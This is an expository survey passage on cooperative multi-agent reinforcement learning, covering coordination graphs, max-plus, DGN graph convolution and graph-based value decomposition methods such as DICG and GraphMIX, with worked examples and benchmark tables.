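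Yang and colleagues tested this on a one-step game with two to seven groups of three agents. Each agent that plays B lowers the team's return by 0.5, and the return rises by 2.5 if all three agents in a group play B. In each round only one group has all three members able to play B, so the best return is 1. SOP-CG with trees reached this return at every size. DCG did badly with five groups or more, and the accuracy of its max-plus search fell sharply over the same range. With seven groups, SOP-CG learned to place 14 edges inside groups, the most a tree allows.

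SOP-CG beat DCG, CASEC, VDN and QMIX on three of the six MACO tasks. Training for a million steps on a 20-predator hunt took 6 hours with pairs and 8 with trees, against 8.5 for DCG. A fixed graph linking the agents in a line did much better than DCG's full graph on Sensor, where neighbouring sensors have consecutive numbers, but did poorly on other tasks. Yang and colleagues have no proof that the choice of graph converges.

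### Where pairs are not enough

A team's long-run value need not be a sum over pairs of agents, even if its reward is. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also assume that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, and that each agent acts on its own state. The value of a fixed policy is then exactly a sum over pairs, because no other agent can affect a pair's future rewards. VDN's sum over individual agents requires stronger assumptions, since it cannot represent rewards that depend jointly on two agents.

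Agents that coordinate through messages break the last assumption, since their actions depend on their teammates' states. The method also trains each pair towards the most it could earn by itself. In the line example, those maxima are 10 and 6, which add up to 16, although no joint action earns more than 10. DCG avoids this by maximising the total over joint actions.

The method is meant to handle constraints such as avoiding collisions. Every pair has one payoff for the task and another for the constraint, and the agents choose actions by the task payoff plus $\lambda$ times the constraint payoff. Suppose one action scores 10 on the task and −5 on the constraint, and another scores 9 and −1. The agents prefer the second action once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25. Because $\lambda$ is used only when the agents choose actions, one trained model can produce the whole range of behavior from bold to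 cautious. In a navigation task with 3 to 10 agents, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues found that the method offered better trade-offs between task and constraint than QMIX, DCG and several other methods, which they had to retrain for each balance.

Some rewards do not split into pairs even in one step. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs*, give a game in which four agents choose A or B and the reward depends on how many choose B. Since the agents are interchangeable, any sum over pairs that fits best is a quadratic function of that number, and these rewards are not:

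| Agents choosing B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 8 |
| Best sum over pairs, uniform exploration | 1.31 | −0.51 | −0.39 | 1.69 | 5.71 |
| Learned by DCG | 1.32 | −0.89 | −0.77 | 1.41 | 5.89 |
| Learned by the non-linear graph | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 8.02 |

DCG still ranks four Bs first. But in an earlier step, agent 1 chooses between this game and one that always gives a reward of 7. DCG estimates this game's value at less than 6, so agent 1 chooses the guaranteed 7, as VDN did in the two-step game that Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues used to motivate QMIX.

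The non-linear method passes the utilities and payoffs through a small mixing network, so plain max-plus no longer works, because it needs a sum. However, each hidden unit of the mixer is linear on either side of zero. Three hidden units give eight combinations of sides, and for each one the mixer is a weighted sum that max-plus can handle. Kang and colleagues keep the weights after the first layer non-negative, which makes the mixer's output equal to the largest of these eight sums. Running max-plus on all eight and keeping the best joint action therefore gives the true maximum, provided that max-plus correctly maximizes each sum.

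The number of combinations doubles with every hidden unit, so a faster version starts from one combination, finds its best joint action, and moves to the combination that action falls in. This version took 50 to 65% less time and found joint actions of nearly the same value. The method outperformed DCG on the MACO tasks. Its mixer takes the global state as input, and the agents need the mixer to choose their actions, whereas QMIX can discard its mixer after training.

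### Action-Graph Policies

*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare et al., 2026) uses a graph to inform each agent's choice instead of searching for the best joint action. The graph has one node for each action of each agent, initialized from the agent's observation and the action's identity. Attention layers then update each node using a learned weighted average of all the others. Each agent averages its own nodes into a "coordination context", feeds this and its history into its utility function, and takes the action with the highest utility. All agents choose at the same time.

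The argument for the method starts from a theorem that a value decomposition can represent a joint value exactly and the agents' separate greedy choices can still miss the best joint action. The proof uses two agents whose utilities are 0 for action 0 and 1 for action 1. It adds an edge payoff of 3 for (0, 0), −2 for the mixed pairs and 0 for (1, 1). The joint values are then 3 for (0, 0), 2 for (1, 1) and −1 for the mixed pairs. Each agent's utility favours action 1, so the agents choose (1, 1) and earn 2 instead of 3.

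This proof does not apply to VDN, because a pure sum of utilities always satisfies IGM. If the sum is exact, the agents' separate choices are therefore jointly optimal. QMIX and QPLEX also satisfy IGM. In the example, a coordination graph with one edge, the agents fail only because the greedy step ignores that edge. Max-plus finds the best joint action in one pass. Agent 1's message to agent 2 is 3 for action 0 and 1 for action 1, agent 2's totals are 3 and 2, and by symmetry both agents play 0. Separate utilities could also produce (0, 0) by ranking action 0 first.

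Gupta and colleagues also prove that pairwise payoffs cannot represent every game. In their example, three or more agents choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if an even number of them choose 1. With three agents, the total reward of the joint actions with an even number of 1s, minus the total for the rest, is 4. (The published proof has −2 because of a sign error, which does not affect the conclusion.) For any sum over pairs, this difference is 0, because each term ignores one agent, and switching that agent's action reverses the sign with which the term is counted but leaves its value unchanged. Under uniform exploration, the best sum over pairs values every joint action at 0.5, which gives the agents no guidance.

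The claim that the method's policies are more expressive than independent ones holds only in the sense that each agent's choice can depend on every agent's observation. For any given set of observations, the contexts are fixed and the agents choose independently of one another. One proof has the contexts carry a shared random draw, but the attention layers as described cannot produce one.

In the main experiment by Gupta and colleagues, each of six agents receives a private random number between 0 and 1, and the team succeeds only if the two agents with the highest numbers act and the others do not. An agent that could see all six numbers would know what to do. If each agent acts whenever its own number exceeds 2/3, the team succeeds 32.9% of the time, which Gupta and colleagues give as the limit for independent agents. Action-Graph Policies succeeded 95.7% of the time, while the other methods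 ranged from 23.2% for QMIX to 45.0% for DCG.

Gupta and colleagues attribute DCG's score above the limit to random policies, finite samples and centralised training. A simpler explanation is that the limit does not apply to DCG, because its payoffs depend on two agents' numbers and its agents exchange messages. In principle, a sum over pairs can rank the right joint action first every time. One part of the sum penalises the squared difference between 2 and the number of agents that act, which expands into terms for single agents and pairs. The other penalises any pair in which only the agent with the lower number acts. DCG's 45% therefore reflects what it learned or how well it searched, not an inability to represent the right ranking.

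Removing the links between different agents' actions reduced success to the level of independent agents. It also stopped the agents from sharing information, so the test cannot separate the benefit of modelling actions from the benefit of sharing observations. Sharing was not enough by itself, though. DICG, a rival method that also passes information between agents through a graph network, succeeded no more often than DCG.

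## Sharing features between neighbours with graph convolution

Agents in max-plus send each other scores for actions. Agents can also share summaries of what they observe, so that each chooses its action from better-informed values. *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Dun and colleagues, 2018) introduced DGN, a widely used method of this kind, whose name many readers expand as "deep graph network".

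DGN has no mixer and no joint value. In the original paper, each agent receives its own reward and learns from its own error, so DGN does not split a shared reward or solve the credit assignment problem that VDN and its successors address.

### From observations to action values

Each agent is a node, and its neighbours are the agents within some distance or communication range. The graph changes as agents move. At every time step DGN computes the action values as follows:

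1. An encoder network turns each agent's observation into a list of numbers, the feature vector $h_i$.
2. A graph convolution layer gives each agent a new vector that combines its own features with those of its neighbours. The name comes from image processing, where a convolution combines each pixel with the pixels around it.
3. A second layer does the same with the output of the first.
4. A final linear layer takes an agent's vectors from all the earlier stages and outputs one value per action. The agent's own encoding therefore reaches this layer unblended.

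All agents use the same weights in every stage. Jiang and Lu's main reason for this, given in the notes that accompany DGN's code, is that the layers compare agents' encodings, and the comparison would mean little if each agent encoded its observations differently.

An adjacency matrix selects the neighbours. Stack the feature vectors of all $N$ agents as the rows of a matrix $F$. If agent 2 of four has agents 1 and 4 as neighbours, its adjacency matrix is

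$$C_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the product $C_2 F$ contains the features of agents 2, 1 and 4, in that order. When the agents move, only the matrix changes, and the network's weights stay as they are.

The layer then decides how much each selected agent matters. It uses attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the features themselves. For agent $i$ and a neighbour $j$, the weight is

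$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(\tau\, (W_Q h_i) \cdot (W_K h_j)\big)}{\sum_{k} \exp\big(\tau\, (W_Q h_i) \cdot (W_K h_k)\big)}$$

where $k$ runs over agent $i$ and its neighbours. The learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn features into a "query" and a "key", and the dot product is large when the two match. The constant $\tau$, which Jiang and colleagues set to 0.25, controls how sharply the weights favour the best match. If the dot products for an agent and its three neighbours are 8, 4, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08.

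The agent's new vector is

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} W_V h_j\Big)$$

with a third learned matrix $W_V$ and a small network $\sigma$. DGN runs eight such averages, called heads, in parallel with separate matrices and joins their outputs before applying $\sigma$. Because the layer adds up its inputs, the order of the neighbours makes no difference.

An agent receives information from its neighbours through the first layer and from its neighbours' neighbours through the second, because the vectors its neighbours send in the second round already include what they received in the first. Agents exchange messages only with their own neighbours, but each layer requires one round of messages at every step.

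Agents in DGN, like those in DCG, must communicate while they act, so execution is not decentralised in the strict sense. *Locality Matters* (2021) describes DGN as assuming centralised execution, which is a little strong, because there is no central controller and each agent needs features only from nearby agents.

The features describe what a neighbour sees, but the neighbour has not yet chosen its action when the agent chooses its own. Shared weights help here because the agent and its neighbour use the same network. As with VDN, shared weights also make agents in identical situations act alike, but in two of the original experiments each agent's observation includes its own coordinates, which distinguish it from the others.

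### The loss and the frozen graph

Training is Q-learning on each agent separately, averaged over the agents and over a batch of stored experience:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - Q(O_{i,C}, a_i)\big)^2, \qquad y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a_i'} Q(O'_{i,C}, a_i')$$

Here $r_i$ is agent $i$'s own reward, and $O_{i,C}$ is the set of observations that reach agent $i$ through the graph $C$. A target network computes $y_i$. Unlike a utility in VDN or QMIX, each of these values predicts a reward, the agent's own.

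The target combines the next observations $O'$ with the old graph $C$. If agent 1's neighbours are agents 2 and 3 before everyone moves and agents 3 and 5 afterwards, the target still uses the new observations of agents 2 and 3. This makes the target slightly wrong, because it values the next step as if agent 2 were still agent 1's neighbour. Jiang and colleagues accept that the network should ideally learn on the changing graph, but they found that a rapidly changing graph makes learning hard to stabilise. In a test on the battle game described below, the version with the frozen graph converged faster.

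Freezing the graph also makes a second part of the loss possible. Agents that keep switching their attention from one neighbour to another find it hard to finish anything together, so DGN penalises changes in the attention weights between one step and the next:

$$\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D_{KL}\big(\alpha_i^m \,\|\, \alpha_i'^m\big), \qquad D_{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, \alpha') = \sum_j \alpha_j \ln\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha'_j}$$

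The first sum runs over the $M$ heads of the upper layer, and $\alpha_i'^m$ contains the weights one step later. The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two sets of weights agree and grows as they differ more. It compares them entry by entry, so the entries must refer to the same neighbours at both steps.

With $\lambda = 0.03$ the penalty is small. An agent that splits its attention 0.7 to 0.3 between itself and one neighbour, and reverses the split at the next step, adds about 0.01 to its loss. The current network computes the attention weights for both steps, because the target network's older encoder produces features that no longer match the current network's.

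### One reward for each agent

Cooperation can enter DGN's training in two ways. The first is the shared weights, since every agent's experience trains the network that all of them use. The second is the gradient that flows through neighbours' features. If $\theta$ stands for the encoder's weights, the derivative of agent $i$'s value contains a term for every agent it listens to:

$$\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{j} \frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial \theta}$$

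When agent 1 misjudges its reward, the correction also changes how the encoder summarises agent 2's observation. Agents therefore learn to send features that help their neighbours predict. The gradient does not make agent 2 choose actions that help agent 1, because agent 2's target does not include agent 1's reward.

Jiang and colleagues state the goal as maximising the sum of all agents' returns and describe DGN as a factorised central policy. In their notes, Jiang and Lu describe it more exactly as one set of parameters optimised for $N$ objectives, one per agent. They also write that sharing parameters lets DGN avoid non-stationarity. This is an overstatement, because the neighbours still change their behaviour with every update, and seeing their features only makes that behaviour easier to predict.

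The difference between the two goals shows up when one agent's gain is another's loss. In the jungle game from the original paper, an agent earns 1 for eating food and 2 for attacking another agent, and loses 4 when another agent attacks it. Reduced to one step with two agents, each within reach of food and of the other, the rewards are:

| Rewards of agents 1 and 2 | Agent 2 eats | Agent 2 attacks |
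|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 eats | 1, 1 | −3, 2 |
| Agent 1 attacks | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever agent 2 does, agent 1 earns 1 more by attacking. Trained on their own rewards, both agents learn to attack and get −2 each, when both could have had 1. Better information about the other agent does not help, because attacking earns more either way.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2021) tested a dilemma of this kind in *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which shares an author with the DGN paper. Two agents stand on either side of the middle of a corridor, with one goal in the middle and one at each end. An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −0.01 for each move, and the game ends when either agent reaches a goal. If both head for the middle, only one of them, chosen at random, gets the goal. If both walk to their own ends, both earn nearly 1. An agent that walks to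 its end while the other takes the middle gets no goal reward.

Both DGN agents headed for the middle and earned about 0.5 on average, as independent Q-learners did. Each agent could already see the whole corridor, so sharing observations added nothing.

### Replacing individual rewards with a team reward

DGN's network works just as well with a shared reward, and only the loss has to change. Write agent $i$'s error as $\delta_i = r_i + \gamma \max Q_i' - Q_i$ and suppose the team reward is the sum of the individual ones. Adding up the agents' values as VDN does gives a single error, which is the sum of the $\delta_i$:

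$$\text{individual rewards: } \sum_i \delta_i^2 \qquad\qquad \text{team reward: } \Big(\sum_i \delta_i\Big)^2$$

The first loss pushes each agent's value towards that agent's own return. The second trains only the sum of the values, so one agent's value can include the effect of its action on the others. In the one-step jungle game, the team earns 2 if both agents eat, −1 if one attacks and −4 if both do. These rewards are exactly the sum of individual values of 1 for eating and −2 for attacking, so both agents eat.

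The two losses agree in one special case, when every $\delta_i$ is zero for every joint action. The summed error is then zero too, and the agents' separate choices are the best ones for the team. This cannot happen in the dilemma, because agent 1 earns 1 or −3 for eating, depending on agent 2's simultaneous choice, and one value for eating cannot equal both.

The team reward brings back the credit problem. If the rewards of 20 agents vary independently by the same amount, their sum has 20 times the variance of one agent's reward, and every agent learns from that noisier signal. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, call this a reward dilemma. In their foraging experiments with a policy gradient method, agents with individual rewards could learn faster, especially in large teams, but risked settling on poor joint behaviour. Agents with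 the team reward reached good behaviour in both scenarios tested.

Their method lies between the two. It uses a graph of which agents can affect which others, and counts agent $i$'s reward in agent $j$'s update only from the first step at which $j$'s action could have affected $i$. If agent 1 can influence agent 3 only through agent 2, agent 1's update leaves out agent 3's reward at the next step but includes agent 3's reward two steps later. The method is the same as ordinary learning from the team reward if all agents affect each other immediately, and the same as learning from individual rewards if no agent affects another. In the latter case, Le and Ta's bound on the number of samples needed is smaller by a factor of $N$.

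Yi and colleagues kept DGN but changed the rewards. Each agent learns what share of its reward to give to each neighbour. The shares add up to 1, so the team's total stays the same. If both agents in the corridor gave away half their reward and one went to the end, the other would earn 1 by also going to the end and 0.5 by rushing to the middle. Yi and colleagues report that learned sharing outperformed existing methods in dilemma games and in traffic control.

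*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Mesh Refinement* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) uses the summed loss with a graph attention network much like DGN's. The agents are the cells of a grid used to simulate a physical process, and each cell decides whether to split into four finer ones. A cell that splits ceases to exist, so with an individual reward it would never receive the benefit when, say, a wave arrives a step later. The team's value continues after the cell is gone, so the later reward can still reach the decision to split. The trained cells split ahead of a moving wave and beat rules based on each cell's current error. The experiments mainly compare against those rules, so they don't isolate the effect of the team reward.

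### Battle, jungle and routing

Jiang and colleagues tested DGN on three tasks, training each method in three runs of 2,000 episodes. Every agent had three neighbours. Like DGN, the baselines shared weights among agents, and their networks were of similar size. Among the baselines, DQN is independent Q-learning, CommNet averages the encodings of all agents, and mean-field Q-learning gives each agent the average action of its neighbours.

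In the battle task, 20 agents fight 12 enemies on a 30-by-30 grid, and each agent sees the 11-by-11 square around it. Enemies can move further and attack in more directions than agents, so an agent rarely wins alone. Killing an enemy takes six hits, and a new agent or enemy replaces each one that dies. An agent earns 5 for hitting an enemy and loses 2 when it dies. "No penalty" below is DGN without the attention penalty, and "plain averaging" also replaces attention with a mean.

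| Battle, 30 test games | Mean reward | Kills | Deaths | Kills per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGN | 0.91 | 220 | 97 | 2.27 |
| DGN, no penalty | 0.84 | 208 | 101 | 2.06 |
| DGN, plain averaging | 0.50 | 121 | 84 | 1.44 |
| Mean-field Q-learning | 0.70 | 193 | 92 | 2.09 |
| CommNet | 0.03 | 7 | 27 | 0.26 |
| DQN | −0.03 | 2 | 74 | 0.03 |

DGN's agents learned to surround single enemies and to attack groups from an open side, while DQN and CommNet agents huddled in corners. DGN's lead over mean-field Q-learning is much smaller than its lead over DQN and CommNet, and with only three training runs, the smaller lead is somewhat uncertain. Without the attention penalty, DGN earns a higher reward than mean-field Q-learning but has a slightly lower kill–death ratio.

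Attention made the largest difference within DGN, with 208 kills compared with 121 for plain averaging. Even plain averaging over three neighbours did far better than CommNet's averaging over all agents. Jiang and colleagues credit the graph convolution, which gradually widens an agent's view, though averaging over fewer agents may also have helped.

The full jungle game has 20 agents and 12 food sources. *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* reports that DGN's agents made 1.14 attacks on each other, compared with 2.74 for mean-field Q-learning, 5.44 for CommNet and 7.35 for DQN. The rewards for DGN and mean-field Q-learning were closer, at 0.66 and 0.62.

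Eating peacefully may be the better choice even for a selfish agent. Attacking is always better in the one-step version, but the full game lasts 120 steps, and an agent that attacks a neighbour stays within that neighbour's reach. The neighbour runs the same network, so it could attack back. The corridor game ends as soon as an agent reaches a goal, which leaves no chance to retaliate.

In routing, the agents are data packets that travel between 20 routers, each linked to three others. Packets cannot share a link if their combined size exceeds its capacity. A packet that picks an overloaded link waits and loses 0.2, and a packet that reaches its destination gains 10. The most important baseline is a simple rule in which every packet follows its shortest path and waits whenever a link is full. The table gives the average number of steps from source to destination. All the learned methods were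 trained with 20 packets, then tested with 40 and 60 without retraining.

| Delay in steps | 20 packets | 40 packets | 60 packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, unlimited capacity | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Shortest paths, limited capacity | 8.7 | 13.7 | 14.7 |
| DGN | 8.0 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Mean-field Q-learning | 9.4 | 11.8 | 15.5 |
| CommNet | 18.6 | 23.5 | 27.0 |
| DQN | 46.7 | 83.6 | 132.0 |

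DGN's packets mostly took the shortest path but switched to another when congestion was about to occur. DGN outperformed the shortest-path rule up to 140 packets, seven times the number used in training. Beyond that the network is completely full, and looking for a better route only adds delay. Jiang and colleagues also report higher throughput, but this follows from the lower delay, since a new packet replaces every delivered one and throughput is therefore the number of packets divided by the delay. The shortest-path rule is also a weak baseline in heavy traffic because it never reroutes packets.

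Individual rewards work fairly well in these tasks. Hitting an enemy helps the whole team, and routing a packet around a full link avoids delay for that packet and for the others.

### How many layers and how many neighbours

In battle, two convolution layers gave a steadier learning curve than one. In jungle, performance improved as the number of neighbours rose from one to three, but with four it fell back to the level seen with one. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that information from too many agents can hurt performance, and they cite CommNet's poor results as further support. Attention can give an unhelpful neighbour a weight close to zero, so the fourth neighbour most likely made the weights harder to learn. The test covers only one game, and the main experiments also used three neighbours. The method does not require a fixed number of neighbours, but Jiang and Lu explain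 that their software could not handle a varying one.

The attention penalty helped most in battle, where several agents have to keep attacking the same enemy. It helped slightly in routing, where packets seldom travel together for long, and made little difference in jungle, where agents hardly move once they settle around the food.

In larger teams, choosing neighbours by distance can cut a group off from the other agents. If each member's three nearest agents are also in the group, no information from outside reaches it, however many layers the network has. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, number the agents instead of using distance. Each agent sends messages to those 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places further along, so with 100 agents a message can reach everyone within seven steps.

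Training used a team reward on tasks with 20 to 100 agents, with five runs per method. One baseline combined DGN's nearest-neighbour graph with a different way of merging messages. The numbered graph did better overall, and it also worked on infrastructure maintenance tasks, where agents have no positions to compute distances from. The baseline used neither DGN's loss nor its layers, so the result is evidence against DGN's choice of neighbours but does not test the rest of DGN.

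### Drones and traffic signals

*Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution with Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (Isufaj, Omeri and Piera, 2021) uses DGN to keep simulated drones apart. An edge joins two drones only when the system predicts they will come within 240 metres of each other. Every two seconds, each drone turns 15 degrees left or right, or flies straight.

Each drone has its own reward, made up of three penalties. It loses 1 for every conflict it is in, an amount that grows as the predicted approach gets closer, and up to 1 for straying from its original heading, or 10 if it strays by 90 degrees or more. (The printed formula adds the second term, which would reward close approaches, but the accompanying text makes clear that it is a penalty.) Isufaj and colleagues add up the drones' rewards to track progress, but they train with DGN's loss, which has one error per drone.

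They trained three drones for 10,000 episodes and then retrained the same model with four for another 10,000. Three drones stayed the required distance apart throughout 5,650 of their training episodes, and four drones did so throughout 4,461. These counts include the early episodes, when the drones were still exploring. After training settled, three drones averaged less than one violation per episode and four drones about one. No two drones came within the near-miss distance of 4 metres.

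The drones mostly turned left. When two drones meet head-on, this separates them without negotiation, and such a convention is easy to learn when all agents share one network. It does not immediately help when one drone overtakes another. The evaluation compares DGN only with drones that take no action, so it does not show how much the exchange of features contributed.

*CoLight* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applied nearly the same design to traffic signals, with one agent per intersection and up to 196 intersections from a map of Manhattan. Each agent's reward is minus the total queue length on its incoming lanes. Attention suits this problem because the useful neighbours differ from place to place. On a one-way avenue, the upstream intersection shows what traffic is coming, while the downstream one is much less informative. A shared network that read its neighbours in a fixed order of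 east, west, north and south would get conflicting training updates from intersections on avenues that run in different directions.

Wei and colleagues report that CoLight significantly outperformed earlier methods, but each signal's reward still depends only on traffic at its own intersection. A signal that clears its queue into an already full street gets the same reward as one that sends the same cars down an empty street, at least until traffic backs up into its own lanes.

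## Combining graph networks with value decomposition

DGN and CoLight train each agent on its own reward. When the team shares one reward, a mixer can divide the resulting error among the agents, so several methods combine a mixer with a graph network. The graph network can come before the agent utilities, where it changes the information each agent has when choosing an action. It can also be part of the mixer, in which case it affects only how credit is divided during training and the agents can act without it.

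### The graph before the utilities

The coin task shows what the first placement adds. Suppose agent 1 sees the coin, and the team earns 1 if agent 2 names the right side and 0 otherwise. Without communication, agent 2's utilities settle at 0.5 for both answers, whatever the mixer. With a graph network, a training step works as follows:

1. Each agent's encoder turns its history into a feature vector $h_i$. Agent 1's vector can include the side of the coin.
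2. A graph layer gives each agent a new vector $z_i$, which combines its own features with its neighbours', as in DGN.
3. Each agent computes a utility $Q_i(z_i, a_i)$ for each of its own actions and picks one.
4. The mixer combines the chosen utilities into $Q_{tot}$, and training compares it with a target $y$ built from the team's reward.
5. The error flows back through the mixer into each utility, and from there along the edges into the neighbours' encoders.

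The gradient that reaches agent $j$'s features is

$$-2\,(y - Q_{tot}) \sum_i \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}\,\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial h_j}$$

where the sum runs over agent $j$ and every agent that receives its features. Suppose the coin shows heads, agent 2 answers heads, and its utilities are still 0.5 and 0.5. If agent 1's utility is 0 and the mixer is a sum, the error is 0.5. It raises agent 2's utility for heads, and it also changes agent 1's encoder so that its features for heads raise that utility further. Agent 1 gets credit for useful information even though its own action did nothing. DGN has the same path, but there each term carries the receiving agent's own error instead of the team's.

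*QGNN* (2022) runs several rounds of message passing before computing the utilities, and argues for this design on the grounds that a mixer only distributes gradients. An ideal mixer would train each agent as if it had its own reward, but agent 2 in the coin task would still not know the answer.

Placing a graph network before the utilities requires agents to communicate at every step, even after training, and it increases communication during training. Rashid and colleagues point out that QMIX can train distant agents if they send the mixer their action values and the mixer sends back gradients. With the graph network, agents must also pass feature vectors and their gradients along the edges.

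### The graph inside the mixer

With the second placement, each agent computes its utilities from its own history, as in QMIX. During training, a graph network reads all the agents' histories and sets the weights with which the mixer combines the chosen utilities. In the simplest case

$$Q_{tot} = b + \sum_i \beta_i Q_i, \qquad \beta_i \ge 0$$

and agent $i$'s utility receives the gradient $-2\,(y - Q_{tot})\,\beta_i$. Suppose $b = 0$, the chosen utilities are 2 and 4, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Then $Q_{tot}$ is 2.4. If the target is 5.4, the error is 3, and agent 1's utility receives four times as strong a push as agent 2's.

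The same error also trains the weights. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule for a mixer of this form whose weights come from attention. When $Q_{tot}$ is too low, training shifts weight towards agents whose utilities are above the weighted average. In the example, the average is 2.4, so agent 2 gains weight and agent 1 loses it, even if agent 2 did not cause the reward. The graph can make the division of credit depend on which agents are connected, but it does not directly measure what each agent contributed.

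With this placement, the agents cannot solve the coin task because agent 2 still chooses its action using only its own history, but they need no messages after training.

### When IGM survives

A graph network placed before the utilities is compatible with IGM as long as its inputs are all known before the agents act. The features $z_i$ are then fixed while the agents compare actions, and changing $a_i$ changes only $Q_i$ among the utilities, so a monotonic mixer guarantees IGM as it does in QMIX. The inputs can therefore include the neighbours' previous actions.

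If $Q_i$ instead depends on the action a neighbour is choosing at the same moment, finding the best joint action requires a joint search, such as max-plus on a coordination graph. In the left-or-right game, for example, agent 1's utility could be 1 if both agents choose the same side and 0 otherwise, so neither side is best for agent 1 until agent 2 has chosen.

A graph network gives agents information they lack, but it cannot by itself represent a payoff that depends on a pair of actions. In the 8, −12, 0 game, both agents already have full information, and their features are the same every time they play. QMIX with a graph network can therefore represent the same tables as QMIX without one, and training can settle on the same poor fit.

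IGM requires the mixer's weights to be non-negative and fixed before the agents choose their actions. Li and colleagues point out that IGM can fail if the weights depend on the graph that the current actions create. Suppose agent 1's utility is 3 for sending a message and 2 for staying silent, but its weight is 0.5 if it sends and 1 if it stays silent. Sending then adds 1.5 to $Q_{tot}$ and silence adds 2, but agent 1 prefers to send because its own utility for sending is higher.

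### Deep implicit coordination graphs

A team reward can also train a graph network without any mixer. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a graph both in the agents' policies and in a part of the model that only training uses. Their method, DICG, does not need a graph in advance. It encodes each observation as a vector $e_i$ and computes a soft edge between every pair of agents:

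$$\mu_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_i^\top W_a e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_i^\top W_a e_k)}$$

Each graph layer averages the agents' vectors using the learned weights $W_a$, much as in DGN. After the last layer, DICG adds back each agent's original encoding. Although DICG is named for coordination graphs, its graph has no payoff functions and its agents do not run max-plus.

DICG is a policy gradient method like COMA, but its critic predicts only the team's return. All agents learn from the same comparison of predicted and actual return, so the method does not separate their contributions. In DICG-CE, the agents' policies use the graph features, so the agents must exchange information while acting. In DICG-DE, only the critic uses these features, and the agents do not need the critic after training.

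The table gives average win rates in three StarCraft battles and success rates at a simulated road junction that cars must cross without colliding. The baseline without a graph has a central critic that receives all observations, and its agents act alone.

| | 8 against 9 | 3 against 5 | 6 against 8 | Junction, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 65% | 94% | 0% | 69% |
| Graph in the critic (DICG-DE) | 87% | 99% | 0% | 82% |
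| Graph in the policies (DICG-CE) | 72% | 96% | 9% | 23% |
| QMIX | 60% | 95% | 5% | not tested |
| DCG | 55% | 85% | 10% | not tested |

The critic-only version did better than the version with messages in every scenario except the third battle, where few runs won at all. Messages hurt performance badly on the hard junction. They add input that the policy has to learn to use, and this junction has many cars.

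In an ablation on the same junction, DICG-DE succeeded 72% of the time with equal weights on all edges and 70% with an ordinary network in place of the graph layers. Both rates are close to the 69% without a graph, so nearly all of the gain depended on learning which agents matter to each other.

In a hunting task that penalised lone attempts, DICG still learned quickly and reliably as the penalty grew, while the version without a graph settled on worse behaviour. The limit on monotonic mixers described above does not apply to DICG, because it has no $Q_{tot}$ that must fit every joint action. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict one agent's action from another agent's features. It was more accurate with features taken after the graph layers than before them, which suggests that the layers carry information about what teammates are about to do.

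### GraphMIX

GraphMIX puts a graph network into QMIX's mixer and leaves the agents as they were. In this method, which Naderializadeh, Hung and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Graph Convolutional Value Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent is a node that starts with one number, the utility of the action it took. Attention over the agents' recurrent states gives the edge weights $w_{uv}$, and a layer updates each node:

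$$h_v = \mathrm{MLP}_+\Big(\sum_u w_{uv}\, Q_u\Big)$$

$\mathrm{MLP}_+$ is a small network with non-negative weights, which hypernetworks produce from the global state. The mixer averages the nodes' vectors and turns the average into $Q_{tot}$ with another set of non-negative weights. The edge weights depend on the agents' histories but not on their current actions, so IGM holds. If all edges have the same weight, every node ends up with the same vector, and $Q_{tot}$ is a non-decreasing function of VDN's sum.

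GraphMIX can also divide the reward explicitly. From the final vectors it computes a share $\alpha_v$ for each agent. The shares are positive and add up to 1. Each agent then has a second loss, based on its own error:

$$\alpha_v r + \gamma \max_{a_v'} Q_v(h_v', a_v') - Q_v(h_v, a_v)$$

where $h_v$ and $h_v'$ here stand for agent $v$'s histories at this step and the next. Adding up the agents' targets gives $r + \gamma \sum_v \max Q_v$, which is VDN's target. The second loss thus pushes the plain sum of the utilities towards the team's value, while the first does the same for the mixer's output. It also makes a utility predict a share of the reward, whereas in QMIX a utility only ranks actions. Since every share is positive, an agent that did nothing still gets part of any positive reward.

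The weights used to compute the shares can be negative, but they affect only the shares. $Q_{tot}$ therefore stays monotonic and still cannot represent the 8, −12, 0 game, although Naderializadeh and colleagues write that these weights take the mixer beyond monotonic functions.

In tests on nine StarCraft battles rated hard or very hard, with five runs each, GraphMIX did considerably better than QMIX on four and better than Weighted QMIX on five. Its second loss was switched on or off separately for each battle, an option QMIX doesn't have. The second loss was off in two of the four battles where GraphMIX beat QMIX, so the graph mixer itself made the difference there.

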